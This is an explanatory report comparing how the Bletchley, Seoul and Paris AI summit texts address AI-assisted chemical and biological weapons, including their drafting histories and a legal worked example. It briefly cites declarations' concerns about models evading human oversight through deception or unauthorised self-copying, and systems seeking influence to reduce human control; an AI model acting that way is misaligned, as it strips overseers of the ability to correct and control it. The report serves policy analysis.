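# What the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summit declarations say about weapons of mass destruction

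## What are the three texts, and how do governments agree their wording?

The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the Paris statement are agreements on artificial intelligence that governments reached at three summits between November 2023 and February 2025. None of them is a treaty. They differ in how they address the danger that someone might use AI to help kill many people. At Bletchley governments expressed concern about risks in "biotechnology", in Seoul they named chemical and biological weapons, and in Paris they named no weapon.

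India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

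### The three summits

The United Kingdom convened the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published beforehand, confined the summit mainly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It focused on two kinds of risk, misuse (for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and lost jobs largely to other forums. About 150 people attended, including government leaders, ministers, company heads and academics, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the text that the UK published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries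 Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This is the text to compare because every government present endorsed it. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024, with an agenda of safety, innovation and inclusivity. The British had promised only a "mini virtual summit" in their press release from Bletchley, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The summit produced three texts, which all appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

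The ministers' text is the main Seoul text for this report, because the leaders' declaration does not mention weapons and the ministers' text has nearly as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration. Confusing the two gives a false picture of Seoul. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 11 Seoul signatories, mostly Western. That is correct for the leaders' declaration, but the ministers' signatories also include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia.

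France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Participants, including heads of state and government, came from more than 100 countries. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the aims as wider access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective, inclusive global governance. Of the summit's five themes, "trust in AI" was the closest to Bletchley's subject. This report compares the summit's general declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, with the earlier texts. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The Brussels Times's *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

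### How the wording gets agreed

Governments agree the wording in the usual way for international communiqués. The host circulates a draft, officials in other capitals send back changes, and the host revises it. Any government can object to a phrase. If its objection fails, it can accept the phrase or decline to endorse the declaration.

No negotiating record is publicly known for any of the three texts. The best evidence of the process comes from the EU, because its member governments have to approve what the European Commission, the EU's executive, endorses on their behalf, and those approvals produce documents.

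EU documents suggest that negotiators settled the Bletchley wording before the summit. The Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents has an entry, *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023), that includes a "final version of the communiqué" dated 25 October 2023, a week before the summit opened. The Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, then asked each government to vote yes or no by five o'clock on 30 October, in *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). A government could attach a statement, but the form left no room for amendments. All of them voted yes, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2023), so the EU had approved its endorsement before the summit began.

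Governments agreed the Seoul text in more of a hurry, and it stayed open to changes for longer. The Commission told member governments that the hosts had informed it late that there would be documents to sign. National officials saw drafts on 8 May 2024 and sent written comments, and five days later the Commission submitted revised versions, according to the Council's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). The same note allowed further changes before the summit, provided they did not alter the substance of the EU's positions. Officials discussed drafts of the Paris statement at three meetings in January 2025, according to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

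A draft can circulate before the list of endorsing countries is settled. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the draft of the New Delhi text that EU officials received on 10 February 2026, still has "(number) countries" in its preamble and lists the endorsers as A, B and C. Fortune reported that observers expected the declaration on a Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, with both the United States and China endorsing it.

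The EU classes texts of this kind as "non-binding instruments". A government that endorses one takes on no legal duty, and no court can enforce it. But a government that later disowns the text does itself some political harm, which is presumably why officials argue over single nouns.

### Declarations, summaries, press releases and pledges

Summits produce several kinds of document, which people often quote as if they were interchangeable. The three main texts are consensus texts, meaning that every government endorsing one has accepted all of its wording. They are therefore the best evidence of what the whole group could accept, but poor evidence of what any one government wanted, because the keenest and the most reluctant governments endorse the same text.

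A chair's summary is the host's own account of a meeting, and the other participants need not approve it. The UK government published one for each first-day roundtable at Bletchley in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), stating that it did so as chair of the summit. The summary of the misuse roundtable, which the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne chaired, mentions the design of biological or chemical weapons, but the Declaration of the same day does not. The summary is evidence that participants discussed such weapons, but not that 28 governments would have endorsed a sentence about them, and the EU had approved the communiqué two days before the roundtable met. The longer Chair's Summary of 2 November needs even more careful reading, because it mixes reports of the discussion with points that the UK described as its own priorities.

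Press releases are looser again. Ministers at Bletchley wrote of AI systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful"; in the UK government's release the second phrase became "potentially dangerous". The Seoul release, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, has AI helping "malicious actors" to get chemical or biological weapons. The ministers had written "non-state actors", a term for people and groups who act without a state's lawful authority, such as terrorists. The difference is a real one, since a malicious actor could be a government. (The release does quote the exact words further down, in its notes for editors.)

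At Seoul, 16 technology firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they were to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. The leaders' declaration only "notes" these commitments, so they show what companies promised and very little about what governments agreed. The UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes* (2023), from Bletchley, lists leaders of ten countries and the EU alongside ten AI companies, with a plan to collaborate on testing new models against national security and other risks. Leaders of the same ten countries, which do not include China, agreed the Seoul Declaration six months later.

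### The weapons and the law

Officials use "weapons of mass destruction" to mean nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, following a United Nations definition of 1948. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covers the same four categories, but officials also use it for hazards that are not weapons, such as a leak at a chemical plant.

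The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of weapons made from germs or toxins. It has no inspectorate. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank wrote that agreement on biological dangers should come fairly easily because all the countries at Bletchley were parties to the convention. He was slightly wrong about the membership, since Israel was at Bletchley and had not signed.

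The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold, and an organisation in The Hague carries out inspections. Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it. When the Seoul ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with this convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, they added "in accordance with each state's obligations", which allows a country outside a treaty to agree to the statement.

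Both conventions bind states but not terrorist groups. The UN Security Council addressed that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to use criminal law and controls on sensitive materials to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and their means of delivery, away from non-state actors. Members do not need to ratify the resolution for it to bind them.

AI is relevant because making such a weapon takes knowledge and practical skill as well as materials. A general-purpose model can collect scattered information, explain it to someone without the training and help when a step goes wrong. A separate worry is that specialised models trained on biological data might help to design something new. Frank points out that a US executive order issued days before Bletchley set a lower computing threshold for mandatory reporting on these biological models than on any others.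 The risk from a model depends on how much it adds to what a person could already do, so a RAND Corporation study under way at the time compared language models with ordinary internet searching. The Bletchley misuse roundtable judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors, and expected the risk to grow. This judgement was about 2023 models and should not be applied to current ones.

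A footnote to the Paris text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This excludes a state's own military programme, but a terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help would still seem to be covered.

### Reading drafts, gaps and lists of names

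Comparing two drafts can show that the wording changed, but not who changed it. In the 7 February 2025 version of the Paris text, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the version the Élysée released four days later, they only took note of discussions in international forums. A government may have disliked the idea of a mapping, or the French may have noticed that little or no mapping had been done, but neither document gives the reason. All EU governments had voted for the earlier wording by 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), which is a weak hint that none of them asked for the change.

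Omissions are even harder to interpret. A word may be missing because somebody refused it, because nobody cared enough to propose it, or because the meeting was about something else. Refusal is more likely if an earlier draft contained the word, though drafters also cut for length. A broad agenda makes the last explanation more likely, and the Council described the scope of Paris as broader than the scope of the two earlier summits. The explanations can also overlap, since a host may choose a broad agenda partly because it expects a dispute over a narrow one.

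The lists of endorsers also contain errors, and they are an incomplete guide to governments' positions. The list in the Élysée's release names Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, while the later Canadian copy names each once. The Élysée's list also includes bodies that are not governments, such as the AI company Hugging Face. A government can appear on a list and still have private reservations. Italy voted for the Paris statement but in the same procedure reserved its position on one of the initiatives in it. A missing name is at least as ambiguous. China took part in the Seoul ministers' discussions, as the UK government confirmed on the day, but is absent from their list, which gives no reason.

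## What does each text say about weapons and mass-casualty misuse?

Only the Seoul Ministerial Statement contains the word "weapons". A reader can infer a reference to biological weapons from several sentences of the Bletchley Declaration taken together. The Paris statement doesn't support such an inference, and its closest link to weapons is a reference to a G7 process that produced a separate document. None of the three contains the words "nuclear" or "terrorist".

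| | Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Paris statement (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field or weapon named | "cybersecurity and biotechnology"; no weapon | "chemical or biological weapons" and "their means of delivery" | None |
| Who might misuse AI | Nobody in particular | "non-state actors" | Nobody |
| Acts covered | "intentional misuse" | Help with "development, production, acquisition or use" | None |
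| How grave the harm is | "serious, even catastrophic" | "severe" | No description |
| Hedging words | "may arise", "potential", "domains such as" | "could", "potential", "meaningfully" | No claim about misuse to hedge |
| Law cited | No weapons law, only "applicable legal frameworks" | Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, Resolution 1540, human rights law | Humanitarian and human rights law, in general terms |
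| Action promised | Study the risks, build national policies, support a research network | Identify thresholds and develop proposals before the Paris summit | Keep addressing risks to "information integrity", continue work on transparency |

### Bletchley: misuse, biotechnology and catastrophe in separate sentences

The fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI to include both general-purpose models and equally advanced "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. A specialised model for designing proteins or molecules could therefore count, as well as a chatbot.

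The Bletchley Declaration says that "substantial risks may arise" from "potential intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control", meaning AI systems that act against what people intended. That passage does not specify who might misuse the models or for what purpose. The next sentence gives only a reason for worry, which is that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

The Bletchley Declaration says governments are "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and where AI might amplify disinformation. It warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and says that understanding these risks better is "especially urgent".

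The Bletchley Declaration covers biological weapons only if the reader makes three assumptions. The first is that "such risks" means misuse, although the phrase refers to both misuse and loss of control. The second is that misuse of biotechnology means making a weapon, although it could also mean stealing genetic data or releasing an engineered organism without permission. The third is that the sentence about catastrophe applies to biotechnology, although it doesn't name a field.

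These are all sensible guesses. The UK's introduction to the summit had given a biological attack as an example of misuse, so anyone who knew the agenda would probably make them without noticing. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), a paper on AI policy and technology, illustrates the declaration's misuse risk with the development of "cyberattacks or biological weapons". The declaration mentions cybersecurity, but the paper added the weapons. The vague wording would also have suited any government unwilling to sign a statement about weapons.

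The declaration does not contain the words "chemical" or "chemistry". The phrase "domains such as" leaves its list open, so a reader could include chemistry, but could include finance or aviation on the same basis.

The commitments in the Bletchley Declaration are as general as its concerns. Governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They said developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through safety testing. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, in part to help prevent "misuse", a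 word the declaration uses only one other time. The declaration doesn't mention any weapons treaty.

### Seoul: two named weapons, carefully hedged

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the weapons in paragraph 1.3, but that passage depends on paragraph 1.2. In 1.2, the ministers recognised a role for governments in managing the risks of frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes models that a government keeps for its own use. They also acknowledged that governments share a role with companies and researchers in identifying thresholds at which the risks would be "severe without appropriate mitigations".

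Mitigations are safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a threshold of this kind depends on what the model could do without them. The same paragraph makes this slightly less clear by including "implemented safeguards" among the criteria for assessing risk. The ministers probably meant that governments would first assess how dangerous the model is without safeguards and then how well its safeguards work, but they did not set out an order.

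Paragraph 1.3 then gives an example. Ministers recognised that a severe risk "could" come from a model's "potential" ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" working on chemical or biological weapons.

The ministers hedged twice, writing that a "potential" capability "could" pose a severe risk. They accepted that if a model could give this kind of help, its risk may belong in the severe category, which is more than any government at Bletchley had to accept in writing. They did not claim that any model in May 2024 could help anyone make a weapon, or predict that one would. The Seoul statement is milder than the Bletchley declaration about the scale of the harm, though. It drops the word "catastrophic" and does not refer to large numbers of deaths.

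"Meaningfully" is the hardest word in the passage to apply. A library also helps someone who is trying to make a weapon, so the word has to exclude trivial help, but the ministers gave no test for it. They did not say whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or an expert friend, or how much training to assume the user has. AI companies have since had to decide for themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a threshold from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy such weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic declared, provisionally and as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed it. "Significantly" is not much easier to measure than "meaningfully", but specifying the user's background narrows the question.

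The ministers left "non-state actors" undefined too, but in the next sentence they cited the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), whose definition depends only on whether a state has lawfully authorised the activity. That definition covers a lone chemist or a private company as well as a terrorist group, but not a government's weapons laboratory. Bletchley's vaguer phrase, "intentional misuse", is broader in this respect because it isn't limited to non-state actors.

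The Seoul passage covers "advancing" the development, production, acquisition or use of a weapon, so a model need not take a group all the way to a finished weapon to fall within it. The Security Council resolution also lists possession, transport and transfer. Read literally, the Seoul passage would not cover a model that helped a group smuggle a weapon it already had, though probably nobody intended that gap. The resolution limits "means of delivery" to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed for the purpose. An ordinary crop-spraying drone would fall outside that definition, but a group that used one to spread a poison would still be using a chemical weapon.

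The ministers affirm the two weapons conventions, Resolution 1540 and human rights law, restating existing duties without adding any. There is a slight mismatch, because the resolution also covers nuclear weapons.

Seoul's examples of severe risk do not include cyberattacks, which came first in Bletchley's list of domains. The other example, in paragraph 1.4, is a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley declaration put misuse and loss of control in a single sentence, but the Seoul ministers gave each its own paragraph, which removes the doubt about what "such risks" refers to.

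The promise is near the end, in paragraph W3. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. A government could keep this promise without agreeing to a limit, for example by helping to write a proposal that other governments then rejected.

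The UK government described the promise more favourably on the day, as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", including for help in building biological and chemical weapons. W3 doesn't use the word "shared" or mention these weapons. The link to weapons is still sound, because W3 refers to "severe risks" and the ministers had already given chemical and biological weapons as an example of such risks in 1.3. Readers of the Bletchley Declaration have to infer the equivalent link themselves. W3 also sets a deadline of February 2025, so anyone can check whether governments met it.

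### The leaders' text from the day before

The leaders' Seoul Declaration mentions neither weapons nor misuse. The copy that the Australian Government published refers only to a "broad range of risks from AI". The annex on safety science doesn't name any weapons either.

The leaders did support applying the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code for companies and other developers. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers should consider when testing their models. These include the ways AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" who seek such weapons. The code's list of weapons is fuller than the one the leaders' ministers wrote the next day. Seven of the ten countries belong to the G7 and had already agreed to the code, which makes the leaders'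 support for it less surprising. The endorsement is weak, though, because a reader would have to look up the code to learn that it covers weapons.

The leaders also noted the companies' pledges, which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The pledges do not name a weapon, but they require each company's thresholds to be consistent with international agreements its home government has joined, which for most of the companies would include both weapons conventions.

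### Paris: information integrity where weapons might have been

The Paris statement has no passage on weapons. One would have fitted most naturally in the fifth of its six paragraphs, which begins with the need to advance "Trust and Safety". In the version the Élysée released, participants use that paragraph to commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic English, "note" is about the weakest verb for mentioning a commitment. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that an early draft had included a promise of "clear monitoring" of progress on the commitments.

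Participants in Paris then promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. This is the statement's only use of the word "risks". At Bletchley, governments had named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as concerns in a single sentence. The ministers in Seoul took up the biological concern and added a chemical one, but of all these concerns, the Paris statement includes only disinformation.

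Safety also appears in the fourth paragraph, first in a list of matters on which participants call for "a global reflection". The others are sustainable development, innovation, international law, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. The reference to international law includes humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and prohibits chemical and biological weapons. But the statement covers only civil uses of AI, so this reference is unlikely to be about terrorists using toxins.

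The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French version, has the same gap. "Risques" also appears once, in the same sentence about information. In the list, "safety" becomes "sécurité", which can also mean security, so a French reader might take the list to be slightly wider. This difference matters little, since the French text is marked as a translation from English.

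The Paris statement does not use the words "frontier", "misuse", "severe" or "threshold". Without them, it has no category that could cover weapons, even if a reader pieces passages together as the Bletchley text allows. Participants did acknowledge the G7's Hiroshima process among other initiatives, and a reader could follow that reference to the code and its list of weapons. The reference to voluntary commitments leads only to the company pledges, which name no weapons.

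The Seoul ministers had looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on advanced AI. It came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its section on biological and chemical attacks describes growing evidence that general-purpose AI lowers some barriers to making such weapons, for both novices and experts. It also cautions that the real-world effect remains unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the key evidence secret and because testing is often illegal. The Paris statement does not mention the report. In *The Paris Summit*, the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, found it telling that the statement had no substantial commitments to AI safety even though the report had just appeared.

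The report also describes a debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, and singles out tools for designing biological and chemical structures. The Paris participants presented open models as part of the solution, provided the models comply with national frameworks.

### A worked example: a group that wants a toxic chemical

Suppose four people with no government backing want to poison a crowd. They ask a commercial AI model to help them make a toxic chemical that also has an ordinary industrial use.

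Whether a chemical is a weapon depends mostly on its intended use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The same rule covers the ingredients, which the convention calls precursors. A group planning an attack is therefore making a chemical weapon as soon as it acquires the first ingredient, even though a factory can hold a tank of the same substance for permitted use.

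Under the Bletchley Declaration, the group's request is "intentional misuse" of frontier AI if the model is advanced enough to count as frontier, and the harm could be "catastrophic". The declaration does not name chemistry among the domains that especially concerned the governments, so someone would have to argue that the words "such as" before the list allow for it. If that argument held, the governments would have agreed to study the risk together and reflect it in their national policies. They would also expect the developer to test its model, but they would not have agreed on what it should test for.

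The Seoul wording fits almost exactly. The four are non-state actors, the chemical is a weapon because of what they intend, and the model would be assisting with "development" or "production". It is less clear whether the model would help "meaningfully". It probably would if it found the mistake in a failed attempt and explained how to correct it, but probably not if it only repeated what any chemistry textbook contains. A model whose safeguards made it refuse to answer might still be over the threshold, because the threshold concerns the risk without safeguards. Because the passage is about a capability, governments could assess the model in advance, without having to work out whether a particular user meant to poison people or develop pesticides.

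Ministers would then want the thresholds and proposals they had planned in W3. Resolution 1540 already obliges every government to have laws against what the group is doing, and against anyone who assists it or acts as an accomplice. National courts decide whether such laws apply to a developer who knew nothing of the group, and the Seoul ministers did not address that question.

The Paris statement has no specific term for the episode. It would fall under "safety", one of the topics listed for global reflection. A government that wanted to discuss it could raise it in the Global Dialogue on AI governance, which participants reaffirmed they would start through the United Nations. The continuing work on transparency might help if developers published the results of their tests for chemical risks, but participants did not specify what anyone should be transparent about.

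If the four people in the example worked for a state's secret service with its approval, the Seoul passage on AI would no longer apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still bind the state if it had joined, and Bletchley's "intentional misuse" would still fit. If the four wanted to poison one person instead of a crowd, the Seoul wording would still apply, because the convention's definition has no minimum number of victims. If they wanted a nuclear device, none of the three texts would name what they were doing. The closest match would be the Seoul ministers' citation of Resolution 1540.

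## Why does the Bletchley Declaration say "biotechnology" and not "biological weapons"?

The British hosts probably chose the milder word themselves, for a text they wanted many governments to endorse. "Biotechnology" was apparently in the draft two weeks before the summit, and no earlier version has come to light. China may have objected to a mention of weapons, but the evidence is circumstantial and some of it suggests otherwise.

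### The draft of 16 October

The UK sent the invited governments a draft dated 16 October 2023. Bloomberg reporters Milligan and Deutsch saw it, and their article, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023), quotes several passages and reports that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. An Austrian parliamentary register gives that date for the final version, so governments probably made the changes in the table within nine days.

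| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| Specialised models | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| What loss of control means | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
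| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of that harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Models whose developers bear special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
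| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

"Dangerous" occurs four times in the quoted passages but never in the final text. "Harmful", which replaced it in two places, is a broader word. A recruitment program that discriminates against women is harmful, but few people would call it dangerous, so the change would have suited governments that cared more about everyday harms. "Most significant capabilities" contains no warning. "Serious" harm seems a stronger warning than "significant" harm, though the drafters may have made that change only to avoid using "significant" twice in one sentence.

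The largest cut was the clause about AI systems that seek influence. The final text still covers loss of control, but as something "unintended". Most of the smaller changes also weaken the text, but governments kept "catastrophic" and "intentional misuse", so they were willing to endorse a grave warning.

The British press release uses the draft's phrase "potentially dangerous". The British may have wanted to keep the word "dangerous", or a press officer may have been working from an old copy of the draft.

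*On the UK Summit*, a commentary written soon afterwards, concluded that the language on the most important issues "was softened". The draft supports this conclusion for loss of control but not for weapons. The commentary's main criticism was that the declaration neglected the risk of human extinction.

The draft is much less informative about weapons. Milligan and Deutsch reported, without quoting the draft, that the UK wanted governments to outline concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The final text names the same two fields in the same order, so the draft probably used those words too. The reporters built their story around "catastrophic harm" and would hardly have left out a mention of biological weapons. The National ran the same quotations but credited Bloomberg, so its article is not independent confirmation.

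All this suggests that any argument about the word "weapons" was over by 16 October, if there ever was one, though an earlier draft may have contained the word. Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, both attended the summit and later described its disagreements at some length. Neither mentions a dispute over biological weapons (Cuéllar (2023), *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*; Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*). But they were writing about the summit itself, which began a week after the wording was final, and they may have known little about the drafting.

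### What the same governments wrote that week

Several of the governments at Bletchley had named these weapons in another document days earlier. On 30 October the G7 published the Hiroshima code, whose passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks refers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" (a comma seems to be missing after "design"). The G7 also told developers not to develop or deploy AI in ways that "facilitate terrorism". All seven members and the EU, which takes part in the G7, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two days later.

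President Biden signed an executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) on the same day as the G7 code. It applied to a class of powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards. Developers had to report the results of their safety tests, including any on the "development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors".

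The order set the reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

Elsewhere in the same order, Biden called for tests of capabilities that could cause harm, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". This closely resembles Bletchley's "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", yet the order names biological weapons a few paragraphs later. Officials seem to use such pairs as shorthand for fields of work, so the declaration's wording isn't necessarily a negotiated euphemism.

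British officials spoke openly about weapons when they were speaking only for the UK. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on AI, told a television interviewer that AI could create cyber and biological weapons that might kill many people (The Irish Times, *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). On 26 October, one day after the date on the final communiqué, Sunak warned in a speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons (Spyro, *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons*, 2023). The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* listed "weapons development" among the terrorist activities that AI could help with.

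The document summarising the summit's roundtable on misuse uses both kinds of wording. In it, the UK government described the roundtable's subject as "risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity", but the first point in the summary refers to "designing biological or chemical weapons".

These documents appeared after the declaration's wording was final, so none of them could have served as a model for it. But the American and G7 officials were presumably drafting theirs in the same weeks, and the British already had Clifford's language from June. The Americans and the G7 also had an easier job than the declaration's drafters, because Biden needed no other government's approval and the G7 is a small group of allies.

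### Britain's approach to China

Sunak took a political risk by inviting China. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that his predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised the invitation, and that Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. By then Clifford, Sunak's "sherpa" (the official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf), had travelled to Beijing with colleagues for talks.

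Clifford described the strategy in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*. He said the British were working on two levels, one "truly global" and one among Western countries. He placed the declaration on the global level, which they had expected from the start to be "thin". He thought China had been willing to engage partly because it felt far behind in AI at the time. Months later, with Chinese confidence recovering, he wasn't sure Britain could still have got even the declaration.

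The second day of the summit fitted this plan, because the UK government listed only the narrower group, without China, as backing the statement on testing new models. Cuéllar wrote that China joined the commitment on testing, but this seems to be a mistake. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports, however, that China's vice minister for science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended closed meetings of government leaders that day, though nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time.

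The best support for the China explanation is that a host who expects a thin text has good reason to leave out contentious terms. China also had a possible motive, because a declaration that linked AI to weapons of mass destruction might have seemed to justify US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips. The United States had tightened those restrictions on 17 October, the day after the date on the draft. At Bletchley, Wu said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, and Henshall reports that an American analyst read this as an allusion to the restrictions. The Seoul text names weapons, and China's absence from its list fits the same pattern but has other possible causes.

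The subject also appears not to have been taboo in China. Clifford found the talks in Beijing "much more pushing on an open door" than he and his colleagues had expected. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, the presenters themselves talked about CBRN, and he was struck by how closely their list of risks matched the Western one.

Chinese diplomats had also linked AI to terrorism. China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in 2023 that misuse of AI by terrorists would pose "a significant threat to international peace and security" (Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). On 23 October, while officials were still settling the Bletchley text, he sent the UN China's new Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on countries to fight the malicious use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals but doesn't name a weapon. He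 asked the UN to circulate it under five agenda items, one of which was the Biological Weapons Convention (Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). An agenda heading is weak evidence, but this choice suggests that China was not anxious to keep AI and biological weapons apart.

Chinese scientists went further in October, when they met Western researchers near Oxford and joined them in warning that advanced AI "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes a Chinese version with the same warning. The signatories included the chairman of the Beijing Academy and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a Bletchley roundtable. They weren't speaking for their government,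 which might have refused to sign the same statement.

A draft with "weapons" struck out at China's request would prove this explanation, and evidence that China had seen and accepted the word would refute it. The British may instead have avoided the word in case China objected. That is harder to test, because any evidence would be in Britain's own papers and not in its exchanges with China.

### Requests from the European Commission

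The Commission is the only participant whose requests on the text are known, and only in outline. According to Milligan and Deutsch, it wanted a process for international cooperation on frontier AI safety. It also wanted the agreed approach to match the EU's AI legislation, including a focus on misuse in cyberattacks and on loss of control over advanced systems.

Neither request gives the Commission a reason to resist the word "weapons". The EU also supported the G7 code, which includes the full list of CBRN risks. The Commission might have preferred to put cyberattacks first, and the declaration does list cybersecurity first, but the draft apparently already did. This explanation has little support unless a document turns up in which the Commission asked for milder language on biology.

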